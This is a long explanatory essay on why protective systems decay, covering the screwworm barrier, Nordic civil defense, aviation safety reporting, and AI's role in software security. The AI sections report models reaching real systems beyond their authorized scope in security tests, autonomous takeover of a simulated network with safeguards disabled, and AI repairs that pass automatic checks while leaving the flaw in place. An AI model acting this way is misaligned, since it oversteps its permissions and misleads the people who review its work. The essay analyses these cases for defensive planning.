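| Generation | Wild males, with 9 million sterile males | Wild males, with 3 million sterile males |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 1,840,000 |
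| 3 | 9,500 | 3,490,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 9,390,000 |

In the model, three million sterile males would be enough to eliminate a population of 700,000, but not one of a million. Programs need more flies in practice because factory-bred males compete poorly and spread out unevenly. The model still explains why keeping an area clear takes far fewer flies than clearing it again after the population returns.

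### From Texas to Panama and back

Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, dates the eradication of the U.S. screwworm population to 1966. But flies kept arriving from Mexico. Confirmed U.S. cases rose from 473 in 1971 to nearly 100,000 in 1972, according to KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*.

The United States and its neighbors then pushed the fly south. Mexico was free of it by 1991 and Panama by 2006. The last barrier was in the Darién Gap, a rainforest between Panama and Colombia, where the land is narrow enough for a small program to keep the fly from moving back north. Potter (2026), in *The Fall and Rise of Screwworm*, notes that the United States had only one infestation between the 1980s and 2026, a contained outbreak in the Florida Keys in 2016.

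The screwworm broke through in early 2023, and the region lacked the capacity to contain it, according to Reuters' *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026). Panama's cases rose from about 25 in a usual year to more than 6,500 in 2023. The fly then spread through Central America and Mexico. On June 3, 2026, USDA confirmed it in a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas.

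For a while the American response seemed to be working. The country had 30 cases in June, 14 in July and only four in August, and Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins cited the figures as proof that the government had acted fast enough. David Taylor, who had worked on USDA's screwworm program, warned before his death in August that the numbers probably would not stay low. By early November there were 116 cases. Charles (2026), in *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*, reports more than 100 new cases in November alone, over half of the total so far, as the weather became more favorable to the fly. The outbreak now extends across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, though it remains tiny compared with 1972. Mexico has more than 1,500 active cases.

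Sterile flies are still scarce. *USDA races to breed sterile flies to combat screwworm in Texas* (Birenbaum, 2026) reported in June that the plant in Panama was making about 100 million a week, while experts thought eradication would take 500 million to 700 million. A second plant opened that month in southern Mexico, with a planned capacity of up to 100 million a week. A third should open in Texas in April 2027, and USDA expects it to make up to 100 million a week at first and 300 million by late 2028. If all three plants meet their targets, production will reach about 300 million a week in 2027 and 500 million at the end of 2028, which is the bottom of the range experts gave. *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reported in late November that the shortage was hampering the response.

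### Was it complacency?

American programs once released 500 million flies a week, but the plants that made them closed after the threat had passed. Taylor saw the closures as "somewhat overconfidence with the success of the program", though he called this only his opinion. Rollins has said that "everyone took their eye off the ball years ago".

But a narrow barrier doesn't need 500 million flies a week. In normal years, the Panama plant made about 20 million, and it could increase production fivefold. That reserve might have dealt with a small breach, but it was far too small once the fly had spread over several countries. Closing the old plants was reasonable if officials thought a large breach was very unlikely, but they had no quick way to rebuild if they were wrong.

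Suppose it would have cost $20 million a year to keep one large plant on standby, and the plant could have prevented most of the $2.5 billion in damage that the outbreak may do in the American Southwest, along with $1.3 billion in emergency spending. The plant would then have been worth keeping if the yearly chance of a large breach was above about 0.5%, or one in 190. The $20 million is a guess and the plant might not have prevented all of the damage, but even at five times the cost it would have been worthwhile if the yearly chance was about one in 38. Officials should probably have expected at least that high a chance for a barrier beside a large wild population of flies.

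Missing capacity better explains why the outbreak grew than why it began. According to Emory University, the likely causes of the breach are disruption to fly production during the Covid pandemic and the illegal cattle trade. An infested cow in a truck can carry larvae well past the area where aircraft drop sterile flies. Researchers had warned about this for years, and CP24 (2026) cites a 2022 report on criminal groups that smuggle cattle across Central American borders without health checks. The smuggling also helps these groups launder money, so they would have a reason to continue even if ranchers and officials were perfectly vigilant.

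American politicians have mostly blamed each other. Rollins blames the Biden administration's border policies, while Democrats blame staff cuts at USDA in 2025. Those cuts can't explain a breach that happened two years earlier, though they may have slowed the response. *Democrats' and Republicans' Screwworm Blame Spin* (2026), from FactCheck.org, cites experts who say that no single administration is at fault. How the fly reached Texas is also uncertain. In Transport Topics' *How did the New World screwworm get into the United States?*, an executive at an animal health company calls the debate "probably a lot of speculation".

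Complacency therefore probably contributed to the loss of capacity, but the pandemic and cattle movements, including smuggling in Panama, better explain the breach itself. A larger reserve of sterile flies might still have stopped the outbreak before it reached Mexico.

### Finland and Sweden after the Cold War

Finland and Sweden both prepared their civilians for war during the Cold War. Both had shelters and reserves of food and fuel, and expected companies and local governments to keep working during an attack. Sweden later dismantled much of its system, while Finland kept most of its own.

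Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency holds fuel, grain, medical supplies and other essentials, or pays companies to hold them. Grain goes bad, so the agency sells old stock and buys new. It pays for the reserves mainly through a levy on electricity and fuels, which goes into a fund outside the state budget. The levy on electricity has long been 0.013 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, so a household that uses 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays about 65 cents. Electricity and fuels together have brought in roughly €40 million a year, or about €7 per person. Importers of fuel and medicines must also keep their own reserves, and they presumably pass some of the cost on to their customers.

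Finland's shelters have room for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. The law requires anyone who puts up a large building to include one. Many shelters serve as parking garages, sports halls or swimming pools in peacetime. People who use them would notice a leak long before a war, but probably not a worn-out air filter.

Since 1961, the Finnish armed forces have also run courses lasting several weeks, in which politicians, executives, journalists and senior officials study how the country would cope with a crisis. The graduates know one another and understand what the reserves are for, which may be why few of them campaign to abolish the levy.

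In its 1996 defense plan, Sweden assumed that a serious threat would take years to develop, so it could shrink its forces and rebuild them when it saw danger coming. The government sold most of the food and fuel reserves, stopped building shelters, and in 2002 closed the agency that coordinated civil preparedness. It resumed planning for civil defense in 2015, after Russia had annexed Crimea. In 2024 it proposed spending more than SEK 35 billion extra on civil defense by 2030, and in 2025 it announced new grain reserves, beginning in the north.

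The cut was partly justified. Russia was much weaker in the 1990s than the Soviet Union had been, and Sweden saved money for two decades without being attacked. The plan would have worked if Sweden could rebuild faster than the threat returned. But Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine only seven years after Sweden resumed planning, and after more than ten years the work is still unfinished. Sweden overestimated either how much warning it would get or how willing it would be to act on a warning.

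The Swedish system's shelters survived the dismantling, but its grain reserves did not. The country still has about 64,000 shelters, with room for around seven million people, because a concrete room lasts for decades even when neglected. Many of them need repairs and new filters.

When the pandemic hit in 2020, Finland opened its reserve of protective equipment, some of it many years old. Sweden had no comparable national reserve, but Finland's supply soon ran short too. In the rush to buy more, the Finnish agency spent about €10 million on masks from China, and its head resigned after the first shipment turned out to be unsuitable for hospitals. The agency had stored supplies well for decades, but that evidently had not prepared it to buy masks in a panicked market.

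The comparison can't isolate the effect of the levy or the courses. Finland shares a border of about 1,340 kilometers with Russia and fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944, while Sweden has been at peace since 1814. Finns had more reason than Swedes to stay worried, and might have kept their reserves under any funding system.

### Near misses in aviation

Airline crashes have become so rare that airlines can learn little from them, a problem any successful defense will eventually face. If crashes happen at a rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). Setting this equal to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/n. After ten years without a crash, the true rate could therefore plausibly be as high as 0.3 a year, or about one crash every three years.

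Smaller failures provide much more information. If an airline system has 200 near misses in an ordinary year, chance alone would usually move the figure by about 14 in either direction. A rise to 260 would be a clear warning, even if nobody had died.

The United States began collecting such warnings after a crash in December 1974. TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

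In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. NASA does not regulate airlines and can't punish anyone. If someone reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. This gives people a reason to admit a mistake that nobody else may have noticed. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

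The number of reports rises when people trust the system more, so it is not a direct measure of danger. Airlines also use recordings from ordinary flights, which show unstable landings whether or not the pilots report them. It is hard to say how much reporting has contributed to safety, because engines, navigation, training and collision warnings all improved in the same decades.

Reports also help only if somebody acts on them. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people in the first major crash of an American airliner since 2009. In existing records from October 2021 to December 2024, investigators found 15,214 occasions near the airport when a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200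 feet vertically. The FAA had the data it needed to see the danger but had left the helicopter route in place.

### Features that may help a defense last

Passive defenses have the clearest advantage because neglect takes longer to damage them. Sweden's shelters outlasted its grain reserves, and a dike can survive a few years of poor funding, while the same shortfall would let the screwworm through. But slow decay is also easier to ignore. The Dutch dikes had become inadequate over decades, and the people living behind them found out when the dikes failed one night in 1953.

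A legal standard makes protection the default, so a Dutch government that wants weaker dikes has to change the law in public. Standards still depend on enforcement and money. More than half of the main Dutch defenses need strengthening to meet their standards, and the 2050 deadline lets most of today's politicians leave the problem to their successors. A standard can also preserve protection against the wrong threat, as it would if Dutch law still used 1953 property values.

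Earmarking money for a defense protects its budget from yearly competition with schools and hospitals. Finland's energy levy has done this well, but its fixed charge per kilowatt-hour loses value to inflation, and its charge on gasoline will bring in less as people switch to electric cars. Governments can also divert earmarked money, as Congress has done with part of the airport security fee. In 1953 the Dutch had earmarked taxes for flood defense, but they were too small.

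Frequent small tests work best when they resemble the real threat and someone has to respond to the result. Pilots' reports concern real flights, and airlines can often correct a procedure within weeks. The collision near Washington shows that a regulator can collect thousands of warnings and still not act. The screwworm barrier had a different weakness, because a few cases a year in Panama tested whether its staff could handle small incursions but not whether the region could handle a large one.

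Defenses are also more likely to last when someone influential gains from the upkeep. Dutch residents elect most members of their water boards, and airlines lose customers after a crash. Airport security has survived partly for similar reasons. American ranchers are well organized and had a lot to lose from the screwworm, but the barrier was thousands of kilometers away and most of them had never seen an infested animal. Beneficiaries can also oppose the work, as some Dutch residents did when they delayed the river dikes that protected them.

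These features come from a handful of defenses that are famous mostly because they lasted, so the features may look more effective than they are. Suppose 1,000 defenses each have a 5% chance of collapsing in any year, whatever their design. About 77 of them will still exist after 50 years by luck alone. A researcher who studied only those 77 would find that some had legal standards and dedicated funds, but would miss that some of the 923 that collapsed had them too.

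The failures described here reduce this bias a little. The screwworm barrier had wealthy beneficiaries and decades of success, and the Dutch water boards had their own taxes in 1953, so none of these features is enough by itself to keep a defense working. A fairer test would list every defense that governments set up in some period, record each one's original design, and follow them all. The comparison of 99 national attempts to eliminate malaria comes closest, and suggests that some long-lived defenses succeeded as much because the problem was easier as because their institutions were better.

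## Whether AI can do the upkeep

Most of the decay described so far comes from people, who get bored, forget, retire or find something more urgent to pay for. AI systems don't get bored, and can check their ten-thousandth file as carefully as their first. If they could find and repair weaknesses cheaply, protection would depend much less on people staying worried. Drexler's proposal for active shields depended on a similar hope.

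The best evidence on whether AI can do the upkeep comes from software, where it can already do much of the work itself. In other areas, AI can help with tasks such as analyzing data from a sewage laboratory, but people still have to collect the samples, replace air filters and release sterile flies.

### The steps of upkeep

To maintain software, somebody has to find a weakness, write a fix, test it, install it on every affected machine and pay for the work. Speeding up only some of these steps helps less than one might expect, because attackers speed up too.

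Suppose defenders need 100 days to fix a flaw: 40 to find it, 10 to write a repair, 10 to test it and 40 to install it everywhere. Attackers who start looking at the same time find the flaw in 60 days, so they have 40 days to exploit it. If AI makes finding flaws and writing repairs almost instant for both sides, defenders finish in about 50 days instead of 100, but attackers can exploit the flaw for nearly all of that time. This invented example shows why testing and installing repairs matter more once flaws are quick to find.

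### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs. Of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted, the systems found 54 and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. In the semifinal a year earlier, contestants had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote repairs for 11.

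DARPA gives a cost of about $152 per task, which understates the price of a repair because a "task" could also be a proof that a flaw existed or a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. That is about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they repaired, which overstates the price because seven teams were working on the same flaws.

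Some AI repairs pass every automatic check but are still wrong. In *SoK*, a study of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI agents, both running on a model from early 2025. One agent's repairs passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected its work on 20 of those flaws (38%). They rejected the other agent's work on 26 of 57 (46%). Some repairs stopped the program from crashing but left the underlying mistake in place, and others changed what the program did in ways the tests didn't cover.

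The two agents used $341 of AI model time, and checking their repairs took one person two weeks. At an assumed $100 an hour, the checking cost more than 20 times as much as the repairs. Models have improved a great deal since, so the error rate is probably lower now, but somebody still needs a way to tell good repairs from bad ones.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects and publishes the results. By November 2, it had found 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source projects, and maintainers had released repairs for 629.

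In a scathing review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted nearly 12,000 new findings from Anthropic in two months but only 15 new repairs. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the review's totals as 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers.

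The figure of 217 undercounts the repairs. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), it covers only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. VulnCheck's own earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), put the larger figure at 421 in September. Maintainers therefore released about 208 repairs over the next two months, not 15. They also had little time, since about half of the reports had reached them only since September.

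VulnCheck is still right about the direction. At 208 repairs every two months, maintainers would need about three and a half years to work through the remaining 4,458 reports, even if no more arrived. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken and maintainers will decide that other flaws don't matter. But Anthropic has thousands of candidates that it has not yet reported.

### What holds up repair

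People still do the slow parts of the upkeep. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed flaws that it has not had the capacity to report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a new service that scans projects for free if their maintainers sign up. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone straight to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

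This gets reports out faster but leaves the maintainers to check them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from the service were not security flaws. They confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. It's also hard to know which reports to read first. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity and maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity.

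Repair has kept up better where projects have paid staff or where someone checks findings before passing them on. According to Anthropic, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Cornelißen's own AI search, which verifies every flaw before reporting it, has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have repaired 80% of them. The effort is small and he has an interest in its success, but it suggests that maintainers respond well to fewer, better reports.

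Patches are still slow to install, especially for operators of power plants and hospitals, whose customized equipment makes testing hard. Theori, which came third in DARPA's contest, had signed agreements with fewer than five such operators when Cybersecurity Dive interviewed one of its researchers. He called red tape the biggest limitation. Some operators also thought their human security teams were enough.

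| Step | What AI has changed | What still slows it down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | Much faster and cheaper | Separating serious flaws from minor or mistaken ones |
| Fixing | Minutes for many flaws | Maintainers have little time, and some repairs only hide the problem |
| Testing | Automatic checks reject many bad repairs | Experts still have to judge some of the rest |
| Installing | Little so far | Old equipment, permissions and fear of outages |
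| Paying | Lower cost per flaw, but many more flaws | Much open-source work is unpaid |

### Cheaper attack

Attackers can use similar models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed.

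Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

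That rate applies only to the conditions of the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. At a real company, an alert team might notice an intruder within 15 hours. These models also still fail against some targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges and none of the elite ones.

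The missing safeguards may matter less over time. Anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards. In an earlier AISI test, such models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months, according to The Decoder. A long run of that test cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with the cheapest open one. If the seven-month lag holds, attackers could have an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027.

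But a company could use the same inexpensive attacks to inspect its own network. Doing so every week at $168 a time would cost less than $9,000 a year. AISI describes a similar two-week exercise in which its staff used AI models to search a test version of their own research platform. They found and fixed several problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Claude has also found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that these included protections that had been silently disabled. People can easily miss such lapses because the program keeps working normally.

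So far, real attackers have mostly exploited neglect. In September 2026, after months of record patching, officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI, but none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, citing a maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes somebody else's server, but a hospital that lets an agent change its own network has to deal with the consequences.

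### People trust reliable machines too much

A reliable machine gives the people who supervise it less reason to pay attention. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed decades of research, much of it from aviation, and found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when they have other work to do at the same time. Both experts and beginners do this, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people did several flight tasks while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, but about four fifths when its reliability varied.

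Modern AI has a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. A maintainer who has approved fifty good repairs in a row may be no more careful with the next one, and could miss a rare bad repair much as a screener misses a rare weapon in a suitcase.

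The supervisors may also lose the skill they need. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterward. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the drop.

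The best reply is that a good enough AI can make up for careless reviewers. Suppose 95% of an AI's repairs are right and attentive reviewers catch four fifths of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 repairs, 500 are bad and 100 get through. Then suppose a better AI gets 99% right, and the reviewers relax until they catch only a third of the bad repairs. Now 100 are bad and about 67 get through, so the public is safer even though the reviewers are less careful.

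The reply works for random mistakes but not if an attacker tricks the AI into making bad repairs, because the attacker can then exploit relaxed reviewers. Defenders can also rely less on human attention. One team in DARPA's contest ran automated attacks on each repaired program for five minutes before submitting the repair, and reviewers accepted all of its repairs. Zhang and colleagues don't attribute this result entirely to the extra test, since the team may also have had easier flaws to repair. A mathematical proof such as seL4's provides stronger assurance than testing, but only if its assumptions hold.

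### Shared blind spots

If most defenders rely on the same model, a flaw it can't detect will remain in all their systems. Suppose each model misses 5% of flaws. Three models with unrelated weaknesses would together miss only one in 8,000, but three copies of the same model might still miss one in 20.

Different models share some of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than they would by chance. Switching to another supplier therefore helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

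Defenders can get more variety by combining different kinds of tools. In DARPA's contest, the AI systems proved the existence of 22 flaws that Zhang and colleagues could not find with fuzzing, a standard method that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see what breaks it. But fuzzing found some flaws that the AI systems missed. The winner, Team Atlanta, built its system around many independent methods, including eight different repair agents. Its win is encouraging, although much of its lead came from running reliably while its rivals' systems broke down.

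Human reviewers also share blind spots. They overlooked a bug in OpenBSD for 27 years until Claude Mythos Preview found it. Adding AI to human review should therefore reduce the number of hidden flaws. Using AI becomes dangerous if organizations later dismiss the human reviewers and drop the older tools because one model seems to find everything.

### The AI needs upkeep too

A company that tested Zero Energy's defenses with GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen every attack fail and might have concluded that the network was safe, but the next model broke in every time. Defenders who automate their inspections therefore have to keep paying for newer models, and an inspection system that nobody updates could give false reassurance for years.

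The systems also have to stay running. In DARPA's final, the second- and third-place systems stopped producing output partway through, and the rules barred their teams from stepping in. Another crashed after producing more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a basic but reliable system would have finished in the top three. Outside a contest, an engineer would restart a broken system if somebody noticed it had stopped. People would still have to do this upkeep, though it is much less work than finding the flaws by hand.

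Trust is harder to maintain because an AI that repairs a network needs access to it. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra keeps to its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. That improvement is welcome, but the result comes from OpenAI's own tests, and a defender would have to check it again for every new model.

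A stronger reply is to give the AI less power. It could look for flaws in a copy of the network and propose repairs, while a separate system with its own permissions tests and installs them. The capability designs described earlier would suit this. But each extra approval slows installation, which is already the step where AI has helped least. The NCSC now wants organizations to install urgent patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and few committees can approve patches that quickly.

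### Who pays for it

Much of the money for this work is new and voluntary. After its contest, DARPA set aside $1.4 million for finalists who found and fixed flaws in important software. By the time that program ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000. The payments went to the teams that ran the AI systems, though maintainers had to deal with the reports. Anthropic's free scans depend on the company's willingness to keep donating computing time.

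The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to OpenAI, has made the largest funding promise. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba says it is finalizing more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, which covers defense against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The cybersecurity work is meant to help organizations that can't afford to defend themselves, where the need seems greatest. The foundation also expects to invest $25 billion "in the years ahead", but that sum includes research on curing diseases and has no published schedule.

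Zaremba calls resilience "a permanent discipline", but its funding is not yet permanent. The foundation's wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, so a fall in the company's value could shrink the grants while the threats are still growing. Finland's emergency reserves receive far less, but the money comes from a levy that continues unless somebody abolishes it.

The foundation could afford something similar. With a 4% annual payout, providing $130 million a year indefinitely would take an endowment of $3.25 billion, about an eighth of the $25 billion. Some of the annual money could pay maintainers to review and release repairs, one of the steps that AI has not yet made cheap.

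## Whether decay defeats the case for a defended world

An endowment would pay for upkeep only while its trustees still thought the work mattered. Dedicated money and AI can slow the decay of a defense, but people can still decide to stop. This suggests an argument against treating a defended world as an end point:

1. A defended world needs continuing work.
2. When the work succeeds, the threat looks smaller.
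3. People do less of the work when the threat looks smaller.
4. They take it up again only after a disaster.
5. Some disasters can't be undone.

If these premises are all true, a defended world will eventually let through an attack it can't recover from, so it isn't a stable end state. But each premise is a tendency with exceptions, and "eventually" could mean ten years or ten thousand.

### Exceptions to the premises

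Some protection needs almost no extra work. Nobody has to vaccinate against smallpox, and in most countries that eliminated malaria, ordinary clinics catch the imported cases whether or not anyone worries about the threat. But an attacker who builds a new virus creates new work for defenders. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) also considers technologies for which destruction keeps its advantage no matter how far protective technology advances. Defending against those technologies would take work indefinitely.

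Success doesn't always make a threat look smaller, either. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recall that 15-year-olds could once bring down major shopping sites and search engines. The industry responded with better browsers, automated testing, better patching and rewards for reporting flaws. New attacks kept coming, so companies had a reason to maintain these defenses.

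A company that faces 1,000 attempted break-ins a year and stops 99.9% of them suffers about one. If its protection slips to 99%, it suffers ten, and its managers will probably notice within months. Serious biological attacks are so rare that the same slip might go unnoticed. If there were one attempt every ten years and defenses stopped 99% of them, the first successful attack would come after about 1,000 years, on average. Natural outbreaks give laboratories some practice, but not against a virus designed to evade their tests. Bengio and colleagues note that measures in different fields can reinforce each other, for example through shared data, but practice at restoring a hospital's computers does not teach its staff to isolate patients.

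Even frequent attacks don't keep everyone alert. BetaNews' *Ransomware attacks targeted at weekends and holidays* describes a survey about ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many organizations cut their security staff on weekends and holidays, and 29% said one reason was that they didn't expect to be attacked.

People also have reasons other than fear to pay for protection. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests competition between countries could be one. He expects AI accidents to recur, so the countries that gain most from AI may be those that lose least to accidents, misuse and disruption. RAND, which published the paper, counts managing large-scale risk as one of five national AI races, alongside developing the technology, military power, economic adoption and global market share.

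If AI added 3% a year to the output of two countries, but accidents reduced that growth by one percentage point in one country and half a point in the other, the more resilient country would be about 16% richer after 30 years. This is a good reason to prepare for frequent accidents but a weak one to prepare for an attack that comes once a century, because a country that dropped that defense would save money for decades and look more competitive than its careful neighbors.

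Defenders can also act before a disaster. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the same done for the most severe AI risks. Pricing a rare danger would make it part of a yearly budget. The precedent is mixed, though, because Congress created the terrorism insurance program only after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

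The year-2000 repairs are a better example, since most of them came before any serious failure. The repairs had a fixed deadline, and any programmer could demonstrate the fault. A test in which an AI model takes over a simulated network also demonstrates a weakness. Biological threats are harder to demonstrate, because explaining exactly how an attack would work could help someone carry it out. Bostrom warns that without spectacular warning shots, the will to prevent such an attack may never appear. He adds that even the danger of nuclear war, which both superpowers accepted as real, led to only limited disarmament over several decades.

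Most of the lapses described so far did repairable damage. Bioko brought malaria back down, and New York rebuilt its tuberculosis program. Even a terrible pandemic would probably leave survivors who could restore their defenses and would stay vigilant for a while. The argument therefore applies mainly to attacks that could end civilization or give someone permanent control of it.

One weak field may be enough for such an attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) proposes a "single domain theorem": if attackers can win in any one field that is sufficient for a takeover, good defenses in the others don't help. This follows almost directly from the word "sufficient", so the argument depends on which fields qualify. The post rates biology as currently strongly favoring offense, but calls its ratings speculative.

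The response to an attack could also do permanent harm. Bostrom imagines that after a few major cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A society that survived the attack might then live for generations under surveillance it had adopted in a panic.

### The risk over a century

Suppose somebody makes a serious attempt at an irreversible attack once a decade. An attempt succeeds 20% of the time during a lapse and 0.1% of the time otherwise, and one year in ten is a lapse. If attackers strike at random times, the average chance of success per attempt is

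0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0209

and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0209)^10 ≈ 19%

In this example, the risk over the century is 19.0%, but with no lapses it would be about 1%. The inputs are invented, so neither figure is a forecast. But about 96% of the risk comes from the lapse years, and that share would stay high under many other assumptions. If engineers made the working defense ten times better, so that only one attempt in 10,000 got through, the risk would fall only to 18.4%. Preventing lapses, or making them less severe, would help far more.

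The 19% risk applies if attackers don't know or care when a lapse occurs. If they instead make one attempt in each lapse year and none in other years, they still make about ten attempts a century, but each has a 20% chance of success, so the risk rises to 89%.

| Situation | Attackers strike at random | Attackers wait for lapses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten lapse years in a century | 19% | 89% |
| Same, but the working defense is ten times better | 18% | 89% |
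| Same as the first row, but attempts succeed 5% of the time in a lapse | 6% | 40% |
| Two lapse years in a century | 5% | 36% |
| No lapses | 1% | At most 1% |

Some real attackers seem to wait. According to Semperis' *2025 Ransomware Holiday Risk Report*, 52% of ransomware attacks came on a weekend or holiday, though those days make up only a little over 30% of the year. Semperis sells security products, and the figure may be too high if victims of several attacks answered yes because one of them fell on a weekend. Semperis also found that 60% of attacks followed a major corporate event such as a merger, but that is harder to interpret without knowing how often such events happen.

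Attackers can easily predict a weekend but may find it harder to spot a lapse in pandemic monitoring. Governments publish their budgets, though, so an attacker could read that a program had ended. Attackers also differ in patience, since a state could wait ten years for an opening and an angry individual might not. If half of the attempts came from attackers who waited and half came at random, the risk over the century would be about 69%.

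Attackers who choose their moment also change how a defender should spend money. *Nature plays with dice* (2009) compares how best to protect a set of sites against different threats. A defender facing chance events should concentrate on the sites where spending does the most good, while one facing an intelligent enemy should spread its resources to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

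The same reasoning applies to years. A steady, mediocre defense that lets through 2% of attempts every year would have a risk of about 18% over a century, nearly the same as the 19% for a defense that is excellent in nine years out of ten. If attackers wait for a bad year, the steady defense's risk stays at 18%, while the other's rises to 89%. A government might therefore do better to buy protection it can still afford in a recession than a superb system it would have to shut down. Passive layers also help, because they limit how bad a lapse can get.

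### The upkeep of nonproliferation

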